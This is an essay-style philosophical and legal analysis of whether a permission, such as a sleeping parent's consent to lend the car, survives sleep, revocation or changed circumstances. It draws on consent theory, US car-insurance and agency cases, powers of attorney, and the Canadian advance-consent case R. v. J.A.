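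A stricter rule would keep a permission in force only while the giver is awake and able to withdraw it. The teenager could follow this rule easily, since she can see whether the bedroom light is on, so the argument from mistakes doesn't count against it. The rule would also protect the parent while they can't change their mind. Dougherty's description of the morality of consent as risk-averse gives us a reason to take the rule seriously. He means that we care more about keeping people out when we don't want them than about letting them in when we do.

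If consent ended whenever the parent fell asleep, a parent who wanted to lend the car overnight could not do so. Letting the "yes" stand is more flexible for the car, because a parent who wants the stricter protection can already get it by saying "be back before I go to bed". The stricter rule might be better where a mistake would harm the sleeper much more than an unwanted drive would.

### Refusals that may not count

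Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he hears them and begs to be untied, the sailors have to choose between his earlier instructions and his present ones. If the song has driven him mad, Dougherty thinks that Odysseus's refusal to stay tied is ill-formed and that his earlier consent stands.

The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder version, with "Subtle Sirens". Their song leaves the listener calm and rational and changes only what he wants, so that he would now rather stay and listen than go home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks that sailors who kept this Odysseus tied up would in effect be kidnapping him, and that his case is like Alfred's. Most people Dougherty has asked disagree. When Egan presented the case at a conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 in a show of hands that the sailors may keep him bound.

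The question was whether the sailors may keep him tied up, and someone could say yes because staying with the Sirens would be bad for him, or because his family is waiting. Dougherty's principle allows for such reasons. The vote therefore may not show that 27 philosophers think past consent can defeat a rational refusal. The disagreement still matters, because Dougherty responds to it by leaving "well-formed" vague, and much of the principle's content depends on that word.

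Dougherty finds it plausible that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic asks, in pain and terror, for it to stop. Sun thinks that carrying on would be a violation, and that pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, especially because people tend to underestimate them beforehand. She argues for a high standard for giving consent and a low one for taking it back. It is generally wrong to act on someone's body without valid consent, but generally not wrong to hold back after they have agreed, so the safer error is to stop.

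She misdescribes Dougherty's view in places. She says he discounts the patient's fear as a temporary shift in preferences with an "alien cause", but he uses that phrase for the Subtle Sirens, where the refusal does count. She also wrongly describes the shift the Subtle Sirens produce as permanent. Neither mistake affects her argument that stopping is the safer error, and that argument seems right for the surgeon.

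A parent who mutters "no" while asleep may not be withdrawing consent. *The Influence of Sleep Talking on Nocturnal Sleep and Sleep-Dependent Cognitive Processes* defines sleep talking as speech that people produce without being aware of it. Some researchers have found that the words often match what sleepers later report dreaming, and that brain activity just before an episode resembles the activity that precedes waking speech. So the "no" may be meaningful speech, but it is probably about something in the dream, such as a dog on the sofa.

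On any of the main accounts of consent, a parent who says "no" while asleep doesn't revoke the teenager's permission to take the car. The parent hasn't made a decision about the car and isn't trying to tell her anything. For the same reason, a sleeper who mumbles "take the car" hasn't given permission. Even a low standard for revocation requires an attempt to revoke. But a teenager who hears "no" through the bedroom door may not know that the parent is asleep. She could ask "did you mean the car?" in a few seconds, and if she hurries out without asking, she has been careless even if she still has permission.

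### Bodies, gifts and loans

Sun's article (*Philosophers' Imprint*, December 2025) is mainly about whether people can give consent that they can't take back. It opens with a 2013 video in which a woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, attached to a rope, and cannot bring herself to jump into a canyon. Her boyfriend Clayton keeps counting down from five. She repeatedly says she doesn't want him to push her, and he assures her that he won't. Then he pushes her and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had.

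Sun thinks Clayton wronged Jessica anyway. One argument is that nobody can know enough to consent irrevocably. Jessica could watch dozens of videos of canyon swings and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares this to agreeing to wear a particular dress, unaltered, to a gala in a year. The wearer may know everything about the dress, but not whether she will be pregnant or hate the style by then. In Sun's view, Jessica's earlier consent was valid until she took it back, and only the "no matter what" part was invalid.

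But people can also lack information when they give revocable consent, so Sun relies more on bodily integrity. She adopts a description of the body as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. On her view, the power to consent exists partly to protect people at that point, and nobody has the authority to take that protection away from their later self, even if the later self is too frightened to think clearly. If consent existed only to serve autonomy, what Jessica decided calmly in the morning could override what she wants once she is terrified.

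As evidence, Sun describes a woman who has told her family that, if she ever becomes suicidal, she wants treatment even against her will. When she does become suicidal, she begs them not to commit her to hospital, but they commit her anyway. Sun thinks they did the right thing, but that the guilt they feel is a fitting response to having infringed the woman's bodily integrity.

The guilt could have another source, since causing someone you love such distress is painful even when you haven't wronged them. The video is also imperfect evidence, because Clayton told Jessica at the edge that he wouldn't push her, and viewers may be angry partly because he broke his word. A better test would be a case where the boyfriend stayed silent or reminded her of what she had asked for. Sun's conclusion seems right in that case too, but less obviously.

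Sun exempts property from her argument, citing gifts, but that doesn't settle the case of the borrowed car. A parent who gives a car away loses all power over its use, while a parent who lends it still owns it and expects it back. Bethany's lawn is a closer comparison, and she could withdraw her permission even for a bad reason.

So the car loan seems to be revocable, though for different reasons from Jessica's consent. If revocability protects the body, it can't be bargained away, but if it is mainly a useful arrangement, people can agree to a different one, as landlords and tenants do. An informal loan for one evening differs from a lease, but the receiver's reliance and the giver's loss, which Dougherty considers for leases, still affect how a parent should use the power to revoke. Once the teenager is twenty miles away, the parent can tell her to bring the car home but can't reasonably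 expect her to leave it by the road.

Dougherty accepts that people can promise not to withdraw consent, and that such promises help others to plan. If the parent makes this promise and then breaks it, the teenager can complain about that, but she still may not take the car.

### A text that nobody reads

Suppose the parent wakes at half past ten, worries about the roads, texts "bring the car back" and falls asleep again. The teenager's phone is off because she is driving, and she doesn't see the text until midnight. The text is an outward act directed at her, unlike a silent change of mind. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains that on Dougherty's later view people can consent by making a request or invitation as well as by expressly permitting something. By the same reasoning, an instruction to bring the car back can revoke consent without mentioning permission.

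The text plainly revokes consent once she reads it, but it is harder to say whether it does so during the hour and a half before that. Dougherty's later view is that consent requires deliberate behaviour but doesn't depend on the receiver understanding it, and Räty discusses a case that Dougherty uses to support this. Angie has moved to a country where hosts clear the dishes to tell guests to leave, but in her home country guests linger while the host clears up. When Betty starts to clear the table, Angie stays, and Betty seems to have withdrawn her welcome even though Angie hasn't noticed. Dougherty argues that if consent can end without the receiver realising it, we have some reason to think it can begin that way too.

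Räty, who thinks that consent which changes a relationship needs the receiver's acceptance, rejects the comparison because people use revocation to protect themselves, often when the other person has become unwelcome or hostile, and it would be useless for this if that person had to cooperate. This is a strong reason not to give receivers a veto, but requiring a message to arrive doesn't give them one, provided that they can't avoid it by refusing to look. Angie can see Betty clearing the dishes and could ask what it means, whereas the teenager has no sign that anything has changed. So the dinner party shows at most that a revocation can work without being understood, not that it can work without arriving.

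Dougherty (2018), in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, discusses a case from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros that is almost the reverse of the unread text. On Monday, Bill asks to borrow Sally's car on Wednesday. She emails her agreement on Tuesday, but he doesn't read it until Thursday. Tadros says that Sally consented on Tuesday and Bill found out late. Dougherty replies that someone who thinks consent must be understood by the person receiving it can explain the case differently, using Hallie Liberto's work on promises. In Liberto's example, Bertha posts Adam a letter promising to be monogamous, then sleeps with her ex before it arrives. Liberto holds that Bertha broke an obligation because the letter eventually reached Adam, but that she would have had no obligation if she had intercepted it. Similarly, Bill's reading the email on Thursday could make it true that he had permission on Wednesday.

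Backdating gives a strange result in the teenager's case. If she read the text at midnight, she would have been driving without permission since half past ten. If the parent woke at eleven and deleted the unread text, the teenager would have had permission all along. Backdating is harmless when it gives Bill a permission, but here it would turn an innocent drive into a wrong because the teenager checked her phone, and so give her a reason not to check it.

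The remaining options are to end the permission when the parent sends the text or when the teenager can be expected to find it. Ending it at sending gives the parent more control, which counts in favour of that option. Dougherty distinguishes being able to make sure that one *is* consenting from being able to make sure that one is *not*. Requiring consent to be understood limits only the first ability, since Sally may fail to give a permission she wants to give. If revocation also had to be understood, the parent could be stuck with a permission they no longer want to give, which would limit the second ability. This second limit seems worse, which is a reason to make revoking consent easier than giving it.

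However, the receiver's interest in knowing which duties she owes counts against this kind of revocation, as it did against the silent kind. Dougherty suspects that people who want to make themselves understood usually can with a little time and effort. The parent could have waited for a reply, or rung the friend whose house she was driving to. Dougherty's argument for revocability also relied on choosing rules that people can follow without making mistakes, and nobody can follow a rule that changes without their knowledge.

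Permission to borrow a car therefore seems to last until the text withdrawing it reaches the borrower, or would have reached her if she had taken reasonable care. (The law has its own rules on notice.) She can't extend the permission by turning off her phone to avoid being called home. If the parent had asked her to keep in touch, reasonable care would include checking her messages when she parked. The case for withdrawal taking effect immediately is much stronger when someone needs another person to stop touching them, and that person is usually close enough to hear.

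If the permission ended at half past ten, the teenager wronged the parent for an hour and a half but was not to blame, as mentalists can say about the silent change of mind. Woodard suggests that someone with misleading evidence of consent may even be *justified* in acting on it, where others would say they merely have an excuse. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* suggests a similar defence, although its argument is about acquiring permissions. If the duty is to let the owner's consent govern what one does, a teenager who asked, waited for a "yes" and relied on it has fulfilled that duty.

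The driver can also be at fault even though she has permission. Suppose she turns off her phone to avoid being called home, but the parent sleeps until morning and never texts. She had permission for the whole drive, but the parent can still criticise her for making herself impossible to reach.

When the borrower reads the text at midnight, the parent is asleep again and isn't thinking about the car. The borrower must still bring it home, because the instruction lasts through the parent's sleep just as the "yes" did. The instruction also permits the drive back.

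## What ends a permission that nobody has revoked?

Suppose the parent sleeps until morning and never thinks about the car again. On Apeiron and colleagues' account, the permission lasts until the world changes in a way that prevents the drive. Selling the car would then not end the permission, though it should, because the teenager could still drive it. If the permission instead ended with any change that would have led the parent to say no, the rule would be too broad, because even a bad dream might have had that effect.

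Five things can leave the teenager without permission even though nobody has taken it back:

- She has used it up. The parent lent the car for one errand, and she has run it.
- Its time has run out. The parent said "tonight", and it is now next week.
- What is happening falls outside its scope. The parent lent the car to her, and her friend is driving it.
- A condition or assumption behind it has failed. The parent took it for granted that she would be sober, and she isn't.
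- The parent has lost the standing to give it. The car now belongs to someone else.

Not all of these end the permission. A teenager who is lent the car to visit her aunt and drives it to the coast still has permission to visit her aunt, though she never had permission to go to the coast. She may therefore drive the car home, whereas she would have to leave it by the sea if the detour had ended her permission.

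### Using up a permission, and running out of time

A one-off permission covers one use, but one use can include several trips. If the parent says "take the car tonight" and the teenager comes back for her wallet, she can go out again without asking. If the parent says "take the car and get some milk", the permission ends when she brings the milk home.

Time limits on permission often go unspoken. In a reference entry, *The Scope of Consent*, Manson imagines a man who asks for a kiss, hears "Oh yes, darling, do!" and runs out of the room. Manson asks whether he may claim the kiss after a trip round the block, a forty-minute bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. The yes plainly doesn't last for twenty years, even though nobody said "now". According to Manson, people don't have to spell everything out because they rely on what they both know about ordinary life. For example, a shopkeeper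 who hears "five red apples" doesn't need to ask whether the customer wants him to throw them.

Not all consent goes stale. Consent to the kiss does because the request was about that moment. A standing permission to use the car isn't about any particular moment, so the eight months between March and November need not weaken it. Powers of attorney, the documents people use to authorise a representative to act for them, work similarly in American law. Under the Virginia Code, the representative's authority normally continues until one of a list of events ends it, "notwithstanding a lapse of time".

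### What a "yes" covers

Manson begins with what the giver intends. Someone who agrees to lend her camera means to make an exception for this borrower and this kind of act. But her intentions alone can't determine the scope of her consent. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient didn't know where it was made, so she can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe. If consent covered only acts whose every detail the giver had in mind, it would cover nothing, because every act has countless features that nobody knows about.

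Manson's solution is to look at which duties applied before anyone consented. The clinician had a duty not to puncture the patient's skin, but no duty to avoid Scottish goods, so the patient has to know about the puncture but not where the syringe was made. On this account, consent covers the otherwise forbidden acts that the giver has the power to permit and intends to permit, for the people she has in mind. Manson applies this to a borrowed car. The owner may not know which way the borrower will turn at each junction, but the borrower doesn't have to ask again each time, because borrowing a car would be impossible if every unforeseen detail required new consent.

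The account runs into difficulty when the person giving permission cares about something that normally doesn't matter. Suppose the patient has a phobia of Scottish things touching her skin. If she says so, it matters where the syringe was made, and a clinician who doesn't know should find out before using it. If she could easily say so but keeps quiet, philosophers disagree about whether the clinician wrongs her, as they did over the silent change of mind. Those who think the clinician doesn't wrong her can compare her to someone who promises to help clean a car today and silently adds "but only if there is a total eclipse".

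Manson leaves that dispute open, but he says that people who want something out of the ordinary ought to make it known. This seems enough to decide the case of a parent who thinks "but not on the motorway" and doesn't say it, because the parent could have mentioned the limit in a few words and the teenager couldn't have guessed it.

Dougherty's book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, argues that what consent covers depends on the evidence about how to interpret it, rather than on intention, as in Manson's account. The teenager's evidence includes the parent's words and the family's habits, but not the parent's private thoughts about motorways. A limit can therefore bind her even if nobody has stated it. If the parent has gripped the door handle every time the teenager has joined a motorway, the teenager has some reason to ask.

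### When an unspoken assumption counts

A permission doesn't lapse just because the parent would have refused if they had known the facts. Manson gives the example of a woman who agrees to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as the start of a relationship and then pesters her for weeks. She would have said no if she had known, but she did consent. Similarly, if the teenager dents the bumper at ten o'clock, the parent would have said no at nine if they had known she was going to, but she still had permission to drive.

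Manson's remark about unusual wishes suggests another test, in which we imagine the parent stating the assumption aloud. If it would be news to the teenager, the parent should have mentioned it, and because they didn't, the permission covers everything their words allowed. If she would find it obvious, it was already part of what the parent offered. She would find "Not if you've been drinking" obvious, but "Not if you're giving Marcus a lift" would be news to her unless the family had already argued about Marcus.

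Someone who lends a car for the evening normally leaves it to the driver to judge the roads, even if they would also say "obviously" to "not if the roads are dangerous". This parent is asleep and can't see the ice. If the teenager drives in an ice storm, she judges badly, but she still has permission to take the car. Drink is different because it damages the judgement that the parent was relying on. A parent who doesn't want to leave the weather to her judgement can say "not if it freezes", and then the permission ends if it freezes. But if the police have told everyone to stay off the roads, it is hard to believe that the decision was still hers.

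A parent's reason for saying yes isn't automatically a condition. Suppose a parent lends a teenager the car because there is a party, and then the host cancels. If the parent said "Take the car tonight", the teenager can probably drive to the cinema instead, though she should be less confident if she spent a week begging for the car to go to the party. If the parent said "Take the car to the party", the permission doesn't cover the cinema.

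An assumption also can't limit a permission if the giver knows that it is false. In the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Gibbs v. Carpenter* (2013), which concerned a crash after a teenage party, one witness testified that the owner of a car gave her keys to a friend who had been drinking and told him not to wreck it, while another guest yelled that this was not a good idea. The owner testified that she had refused. If the witness was right, the owner knew about the drink, so she can't say that she was assuming he was sober. He had her permission for a very unwise drive. (The witness also said that the owner was drunk, which raises a doubt about her capacity to give it.)

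### Seven variants of the case

In each of these variants, the parent said "you may take the car tonight" at nine o'clock and nobody has revoked the permission.

| What has happened | Does the permission cover the drive? | Reason | Is the drive wise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ice storm begins | Yes, unless the parent said otherwise | The parent left the driver to judge the roads | **No: permitted but unwise** |
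| The teenager has been drinking | No | Both of them took it for granted that she would drive sober | No |
| A friend takes the wheel | Usually not | The parent gave the permission to the teenager | Sometimes, if she is unfit to drive |
| The drive is next week | No | The time has run out | Perhaps, but she needs to ask again |
| Someone has sold the car | No | The parent can no longer release anyone from duties about it | No |
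| The parent is in a coma | Yes, for tonight | The parent still owns the car and has not taken back the "yes" | **Often not: permitted but unwise if the family needs her** |
| The parent has died | Not once she knows | The car has passed to other people | Probably not |

If the teenager has had three beers and her friend has had none, it is much better for the friend to drive the borrowed car, although the parent never agreed to it. The teenager can be fairly sure that the parent would agree. This gives her a good excuse, but she is still guessing, and she could find out by ringing home.

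Manson describes a case similar to the sale of the car, in which two people own something jointly and either may sell it. One tells a third person that he may use it, not knowing that her co-owner has already sold it. What she consents to is clear, but her consent permits nothing because she no longer has any power over the thing. Similarly, if the other parent sells the family car at ten o'clock, the sleeping parent loses the power to lend it. The teenager then needs the buyer's agreement, though nobody could blame her for not knowing that.

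A coma makes no more difference than sleep does to a permission that covers only tonight. In both cases the parent can't answer, and the last answer they gave was yes. But a standing permission is safe to give partly because the parent can take it back, which a sleeping parent can do at breakfast. A parent who is in hospital for months can't respond when the teenager has two accidents or starts treating the car as hers. The standing permission doesn't seem to lapse as soon as the coma begins, but the teenager has less reason to rely on it as the weeks go by, and someone else, such as the other parent, should take over the decision.

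After the parent dies, the teenager owes it to the heirs not to take the car without permission, and the parent can no longer release her from that duty. But if the parent dies at ten and she drives home at eleven without knowing, she doesn't seem to have wronged the heirs, who inherited a car that was on loan for the night. So her permission seems to last until she hears the news.

### Borrowed cars and insurance

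Courts have had to decide cases like these, usually after a crash. Car insurance policies in the United States commonly contain an omnibus clause, which also covers anyone who drives the car with the owner's permission. If a borrower goes beyond what the owner agreed to and then injures someone, the insurer may refuse to pay, arguing that the borrower no longer had permission. American courts have applied three different rules to these disputes.

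Under the initial permission rule, a borrower is insured if the owner agreed to lend the car, whatever the borrower did with it afterwards, short of theft or something like it. The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted this rule in *Matits v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (1960). One evening in October 1956, a man lent his wife's car to their neighbour, Betty Mae Hoerner, to visit her sick mother. After a short visit, Hoerner drove farther from home to look for her sister, then spent the rest of the evening going back and forth between two bars. She set off for home just before midnight and collided with another car. The court held that the policy covered her.

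Under the minor deviation rule, a borrower stays insured after a small departure from the permission but not after a large one. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Ryan v. Western Pacific Insurance* (1965) describes a federal case from 1949, *Yorkshire Indemnity v. Collier*. An employee was told to take a car to a garage for petrol and oil and return it by five o'clock. He picked up a girl, filled the tank, went for "a little pleasure trip" and had an accident four or five miles past the garage. The federal court decided this was not a material deviation, so he was covered. According to Claims Journal's *Essentials* (2009), courts that apply the rule consider how far the borrower departed from the permission in distance or time, what the owner lent the car for, and other relevant factors.

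Under the strict rule, the owner's insurance stops covering a borrower who departs at all from the agreed time, place or purpose. Lawyers also call this the conversion rule, after the legal term for treating someone else's property as one's own. Other courts often cite Maine's decisions as examples. In *Savage v. American Mutual Liability Ins. Co.* (1962), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine, a woman borrowed a car by half past nine in the morning for personal business, on the understanding that she would return it within an hour and a half. At about seven in the evening, she was driving several miles from the owner's home when her passenger was injured. The passenger could recover nothing from the owner's insurer.

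But the Maine court said its rule was less strict than some people thought, since it would accept a small departure in time or place if the owner would undoubtedly have agreed to it. The Oregon Supreme Court also doubted that the rules differ as sharply in practice as on paper, and adopted none of them. It ruled in favour of a lumber-yard employee who had borrowed a pickup overnight to move furniture and crashed it near a club at 1:45 a.m. Its own test is whether the borrower made a "gross" departure from the permission. The court considers purpose, time and place together, so a trip close to the agreed purpose can stray further from the agreed place.

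Asking what the owner would have agreed to, as the Maine court did, is useful for small departures from the agreed use. A parent who lends the car for a trip to the cinema would be surprised to get a call asking whether the teenager may stop for chips. The answer is obviously yes, which is good evidence that the original permission covered the stop. The question is a much worse guide for a drive to another city, where the owner might have said yes but would certainly have expected the teenager to ask.

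The three rules determine who pays for the accident, not what the borrower was morally permitted to do. In the New Jersey case, the man who lent Hoerner the car testified that he had told her to be back within an hour, and that when she rang at about half past nine he told her to come straight home. She testified that he had set no limit, and that when she rang at about eleven he let her keep the car until three in the morning. Whether she wronged him depends on which of them was telling the truth. The trial court thought it unnecessary to find out, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld its judgment, reasoning that the state's motor laws are meant to ensure that accident victims are compensated and that disputes about the exact scope of a permission would hinder this.

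Owners, by contrast, seldom think about compensation when they set limits. The Oregon court observed that they usually just want to restrict how the car is used, and give no thought to the borrower's insurance. A dissenting judge in New Jersey objected that the initial permission rule lets the borrower alone decide how far the insurer's risk extends. The rule would be even less attractive as a moral principle, because a parent who lent the car for one errand would have to lend it for everything.

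One distinction in the New Jersey decision does match ordinary morality. The court distinguished two earlier cases in which a driver had retaken a car after their permission to use it had expired. Those drivers had no permission when they took the car, so they hadn't departed from one. A teenager who takes the car next week, relying on tonight's "yes", also has no permission.

### Permission within families

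Family members often use a car without anyone saying yes to a particular trip. Plaintiff Magazine (2020) explains how California courts decide whether the owner gave implied permission. The relationship matters most, and courts infer permission much more readily between a parent and child than between acquaintances. They also ask where the owner kept the keys, whether the driver lived with the owner, and whether the owner knew the driver had used the car before and did anything to prevent it. In a 1947 case, the court could infer permission because a mother who knew her son had driven the car still kept the keys in plain view on the buffet. In a 1968 case, the court could not infer permission for a 14-year-old without a licence, because there was no evidence that he had ever driven before or that his parent suspected he would.

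The Ontario case *Wagner v. Fellows* also involves a sleeping parent, but she had never given permission. A 16-year-old who had just got his learner's licence wanted more practice. He waited until his mother had gone to bed, took the keys from the purse in her bedroom, and afterwards put the seat and mirrors back as she had left them. One night he fell asleep at the wheel and injured a passenger. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the court found that he had neither express nor implied consent, despite some evidence that his mother had been suspicious. The court added that she had probably been more careful than most people by keeping the keys in her purse.

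American courts have sometimes interpreted "permission" very broadly so that the insurance on a family's car would apply. In the Idaho Supreme Court's *Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance v. Hmelevsky Ex Rel. Ridgeway* (1975), Leon and Fay Wright had left their daughter Leona a note saying that she could drive to her aunt's house, about a mile and a half away. She picked up three friends and set off for the Stanley area. On the way back she let one of them drive, which her parents had told her never to do, and he crashed about 150 miles from home. The court held that in a family "permission" means general permission to use the car at least occasionally, so the insurance covered the friend. It said that children who drive the family car will inevitably break the rules now and then, and that insurers presumably allow for this when they set their rates.

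Two of the five judges dissented. One was willing to adopt the initial permission rule for Leona but not for a friend whom her parents had forbidden to drive. He predicted that insurers would respond by charging parents for every licensed child in the household.

The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland reached a similar result in *Insurance Co. of North America v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance* (1977). A mother had told her son not to let anyone else drive, but he let a friend drive while he sat in the passenger seat. When a lawyer asked what would have happened if he broke this rule, he said the car would have been taken away. So he knew that his friend didn't have his mother's permission, but the friend was still covered by the insurance.

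### Young v. Beck

Jason Beck's case in Arizona is about whether parents are liable for an accident, not whether an insurer must cover the driver. Liability depends on the family purpose doctrine, under which the head of a family who provides a car for the family's general use is liable when a family member drives it negligently, with permission and for a family purpose. In *Young v. Beck* (2011), the Arizona Supreme Court counted fourteen states, including Arizona, that recognise the doctrine in their common law.

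Jason was seventeen, and his parents had provided him with an SUV. After he had an accident, they told him not to "taxi" his friends or drive their girlfriends home. About a month later, his mother let him drive to a friend's house after work, on the understanding that he would stay the night and come home the next day. Instead, he drove several friends around while they threw eggs at houses and parked cars. He then took his friend's girlfriend home, and was on his way to drop off someone else when he hit a car driven by Amy Young and seriously injured her.

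Young sued Jason and his parents. The trial court ruled for her under the family purpose doctrine, and the Arizona Court of Appeals agreed in *Young v. Beck* (2010) that the parents were liable. *Implied Consent for Child to Drive Car Exists* (2010), a summary by the law firm JSH, reports that the appeals court found that Jason had implied consent and considered his parents' restrictions largely irrelevant.

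The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011 but described the permission more carefully. It accepted that the mother's permission "did not extend to transporting friends", but held the parents liable anyway. It reasoned that if breaking the family's rules relieved parents of liability, they could protect themselves by setting unrealistic limits or limits they never enforced. The court also wanted to make sure that people like Young could recover from someone with the means to pay. It rejected a "Hell or High Water Rule", under which every use counts as permitted once the owner has handed over the car, but did not say where the limit lies.

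The decision therefore does not support the idea that a parent who permits one drive permits whatever follows. Jason's parents had told him not to drive his friends around, and they had every right to be angry when he did. What they owed Young was a separate matter, because she had no part in the family's arrangements and no way of knowing them.

### Representatives

Unlike a teenager who borrows the car for her own purposes, a representative acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. The problem of the sleeping parent arises more directly in the law of representation, because courts and legislatures have to decide what happens to the representative's authority when the principal can no longer say yes or no.

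A traditional view was that authority depends on the principal's ability to supervise. Meiklejohn (*Indiana Law Journal*, 1986) explains the reasoning that a representative should have no authority if the principal can't understand what the representative is doing and approve or disapprove of it. This is close to the renewal view, but the principal only has to be able to agree or object, not actually do so each time.

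The main American summaries of agency law are the Restatements of Agency, which are not statutes but are often followed by courts. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that under the second Restatement, a principal's death generally ended the representative's authority without notice, and a loss of capacity had the same effect for as long as it lasted. So a representative who signed a contract in good faith in the afternoon could lack the authority to do so because the principal had died that morning.

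Under the third Restatement, the principal's death ends a representative's authority only when the representative has notice of it, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Loss of capacity ends it only when the representative has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. This approach seemed right for the teenager whose parent dies while she is out.

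Under the third Restatement, a representative's authority also ends when circumstances change and the representative should reasonably conclude from the change that the principal would no longer agree to the act. This is a much better version of "until the world changes" because it includes changes that leave the act possible, but excludes those that the representative has no reason to know about or no reason to think the principal would care about.

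In the case of the borrowed car, however, this rule would end some permissions that ought to survive. If the teenager looked at the ice and concluded that the parent would rather she stayed at home, she would lose her permission to go. The rule suits a representative better, because a representative is supposed to carry out the principal's wishes. If a seller's representative learns that the seller would no longer want the sale, there is no reason to go ahead with it. The teenager isn't going to the cinema to carry out the parent's wishes. She is free to go whether or not the parent likes the idea, until the parent says otherwise or one of the limits on the permission applies.

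### Why people needed durable powers of attorney

The traditional rule caused trouble for people who wanted a representative because they expected to lose capacity. A man in the early stages of dementia could authorise his daughter to pay his bills, but her authority would end just when he could no longer pay them himself. A durable power of attorney avoids this by providing that the authority continues after the principal loses capacity.

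The distinction remains in American statutes. Under the Virginia Code, a nondurable power of attorney ends when the principal becomes incapacitated. Arizona's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects representatives who act in good faith under a written nondurable power if they don't actually know about the incapacity. It gives similar protection to those who act under a durable power without knowing that the principal has died.

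Durable powers show that people can validly authorise acts for a time when they can no longer object, but the law required a special document for this. A sleeping principal can't approve or disapprove of anything either, so one might worry that authority should need such a document to last through sleep. Taken literally, the traditional reasoning would suspend every representative's authority whenever the principal slept. If sleep counted as incapacity, the Virginia rule would have an even stranger result. An ordinary power of attorney would end on the first night, and anyone who wanted a representative for two days would need a durable one.

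No court seems to have read the law this way. The third Restatement rules out this reading, because a sleeper's loss of capacity isn't permanent and no court has ruled that the sleeper lacks capacity. The law probably treats sleep and dementia differently because a sleeping principal will soon be able to review what the representative has done and stop it. A person with advanced dementia won't, so they must have said in advance that they accept the risk.

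This reason is strongest for acts that the principal can correct in the morning. Meiklejohn's article covers only acts that affect the principal's property, and someone who wakes up to find a mistaken payment can often recover the money. Waking up protects the sleeper much less when another person has already done something to their body.

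## When is earlier consent not enough for someone who is asleep?

Parents who lend a car overnight can inspect it in the morning and complain about what they find, but someone who is unconscious during a sexual act they agreed to may never learn exactly what the other person did. Under Canadian law, that person's earlier consent doesn't count, even if they gave it freely a few minutes before. Yet surgeons operate for hours on patients who last consented before the anaesthetic. The view that every kind of consent lasts until it is withdrawn fits the surgery but conflicts with the Canadian rule, so its defenders must either reject the rule or explain why the two cases differ.

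### *R. v. J.A.*

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a woman known as K.D. had agreed to let her long-term partner choke her until she lost consciousness. He performed a sexual act on her before she regained consciousness. She estimated that she had been unconscious for less than three minutes, according to the case summary in the Court's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2011).

Two months later K.D. told the police that she had agreed to the choking but not to the act. She then took this back and said she had complained because her partner was threatening to seek sole custody of their son. The trial judge found that she had not agreed to the act, and added that she could not have consented to it in advance. ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* explains that the Ontario Court of Appeal thought the evidence too weak to prove that she had not agreed.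 That left the Supreme Court to decide, as a question of law, whether agreeing beforehand would count as consent. Six judges held that it would not and restored her partner's conviction, while three dissented.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, held that the Criminal Code requires "a conscious, operating mind throughout the sexual activity". People must agree to each act while it is taking place, so that they can ask their partner to stop at any point. The partner must also take reasonable steps to find out whether the other person is consenting, and cannot find that out from someone who is unconscious.

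Two of her arguments don't depend on the wording of the Code. One is that a partner who departs even slightly from what the sleeping woman wanted will violate her without meaning to, because she can't correct him. The other is that a dishonest partner can exploit her, because she usually won't be able to tell what he did.

Justice Morris Fish replied for the dissenters that K.D. had said yes. He thought the Code allows people to consent in advance, and that such consent "remains operative unless and until it is subsequently revoked". This is almost the rule that Apeiron and colleagues illustrate with the sleeping parent. Fish accepted that an unconscious person can neither give consent nor revoke it. But K.D. had chosen not to revoke hers before she passed out, and she didn't revoke it when she came round, while the act was still going on. He saw no reason for it to have lapsed in the few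 minutes in between.

Fish also appealed to autonomy. He thought the majority's rule deprived women of the freedom to choose sexual practices that do no proven harm, and made it a crime to kiss a sleeping spouse who had expressly agreed beforehand. The majority declined to dismiss such touching as too trivial for the law, because even mild touching can deeply affect someone who didn't consent to it.

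### How strong are the majority's reasons?

If the majority's argument about changing one's mind is a moral one, it would also invalidate ordinary permissions. K.D. couldn't change her mind while she was unconscious, but neither can a patient under anaesthesia or a parent asleep upstairs. If being unable to revoke consent were enough to suspend it, the teenager would lose her permission whenever the parent fell asleep. Sun's argument that people can't sign away the power to revoke bodily consent doesn't help here, because anaesthesia takes away the use of that power just as completely. McLachlin answered the point about medical treatment by saying that Parliament had made special rules for sexual assault. That is a good answer for a court, but it doesn't explain why the rules should be special.

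Alberta's Court of Appeal had reached the same result in 2006 on more philosophical grounds. In *R. v. Ashlee*, two men had touched a woman who was lying unconscious on a pavement in Edmonton. ABlawg reports that the majority regarded consent as an ongoing state of mind, which ends when the person passes out. This comes close to the view that consent requires conscious willingness, and it has the same difficulty in court as elsewhere. The law can avoid this difficulty by requiring that a person be willing to have sex and also awake to express or withdraw that willingness.

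McLachlin's arguments about error and exploitation are better, and the history of the case supports them. K.D.'s partner had two earlier convictions for assaulting her, and the trial judge thought her change of story was typical of domestic cases. ABlawg criticises the dissenters for relying on the facts while leaving this out. *Marriage and Advance Consent to Sex* (Koshan, 2016) also notes the earlier violence and the couple's earlier experiments with choking. The dissenters wrote as if K.D. had certainly said yes, but the courts had established only that the prosecution couldn't prove she hadn't.

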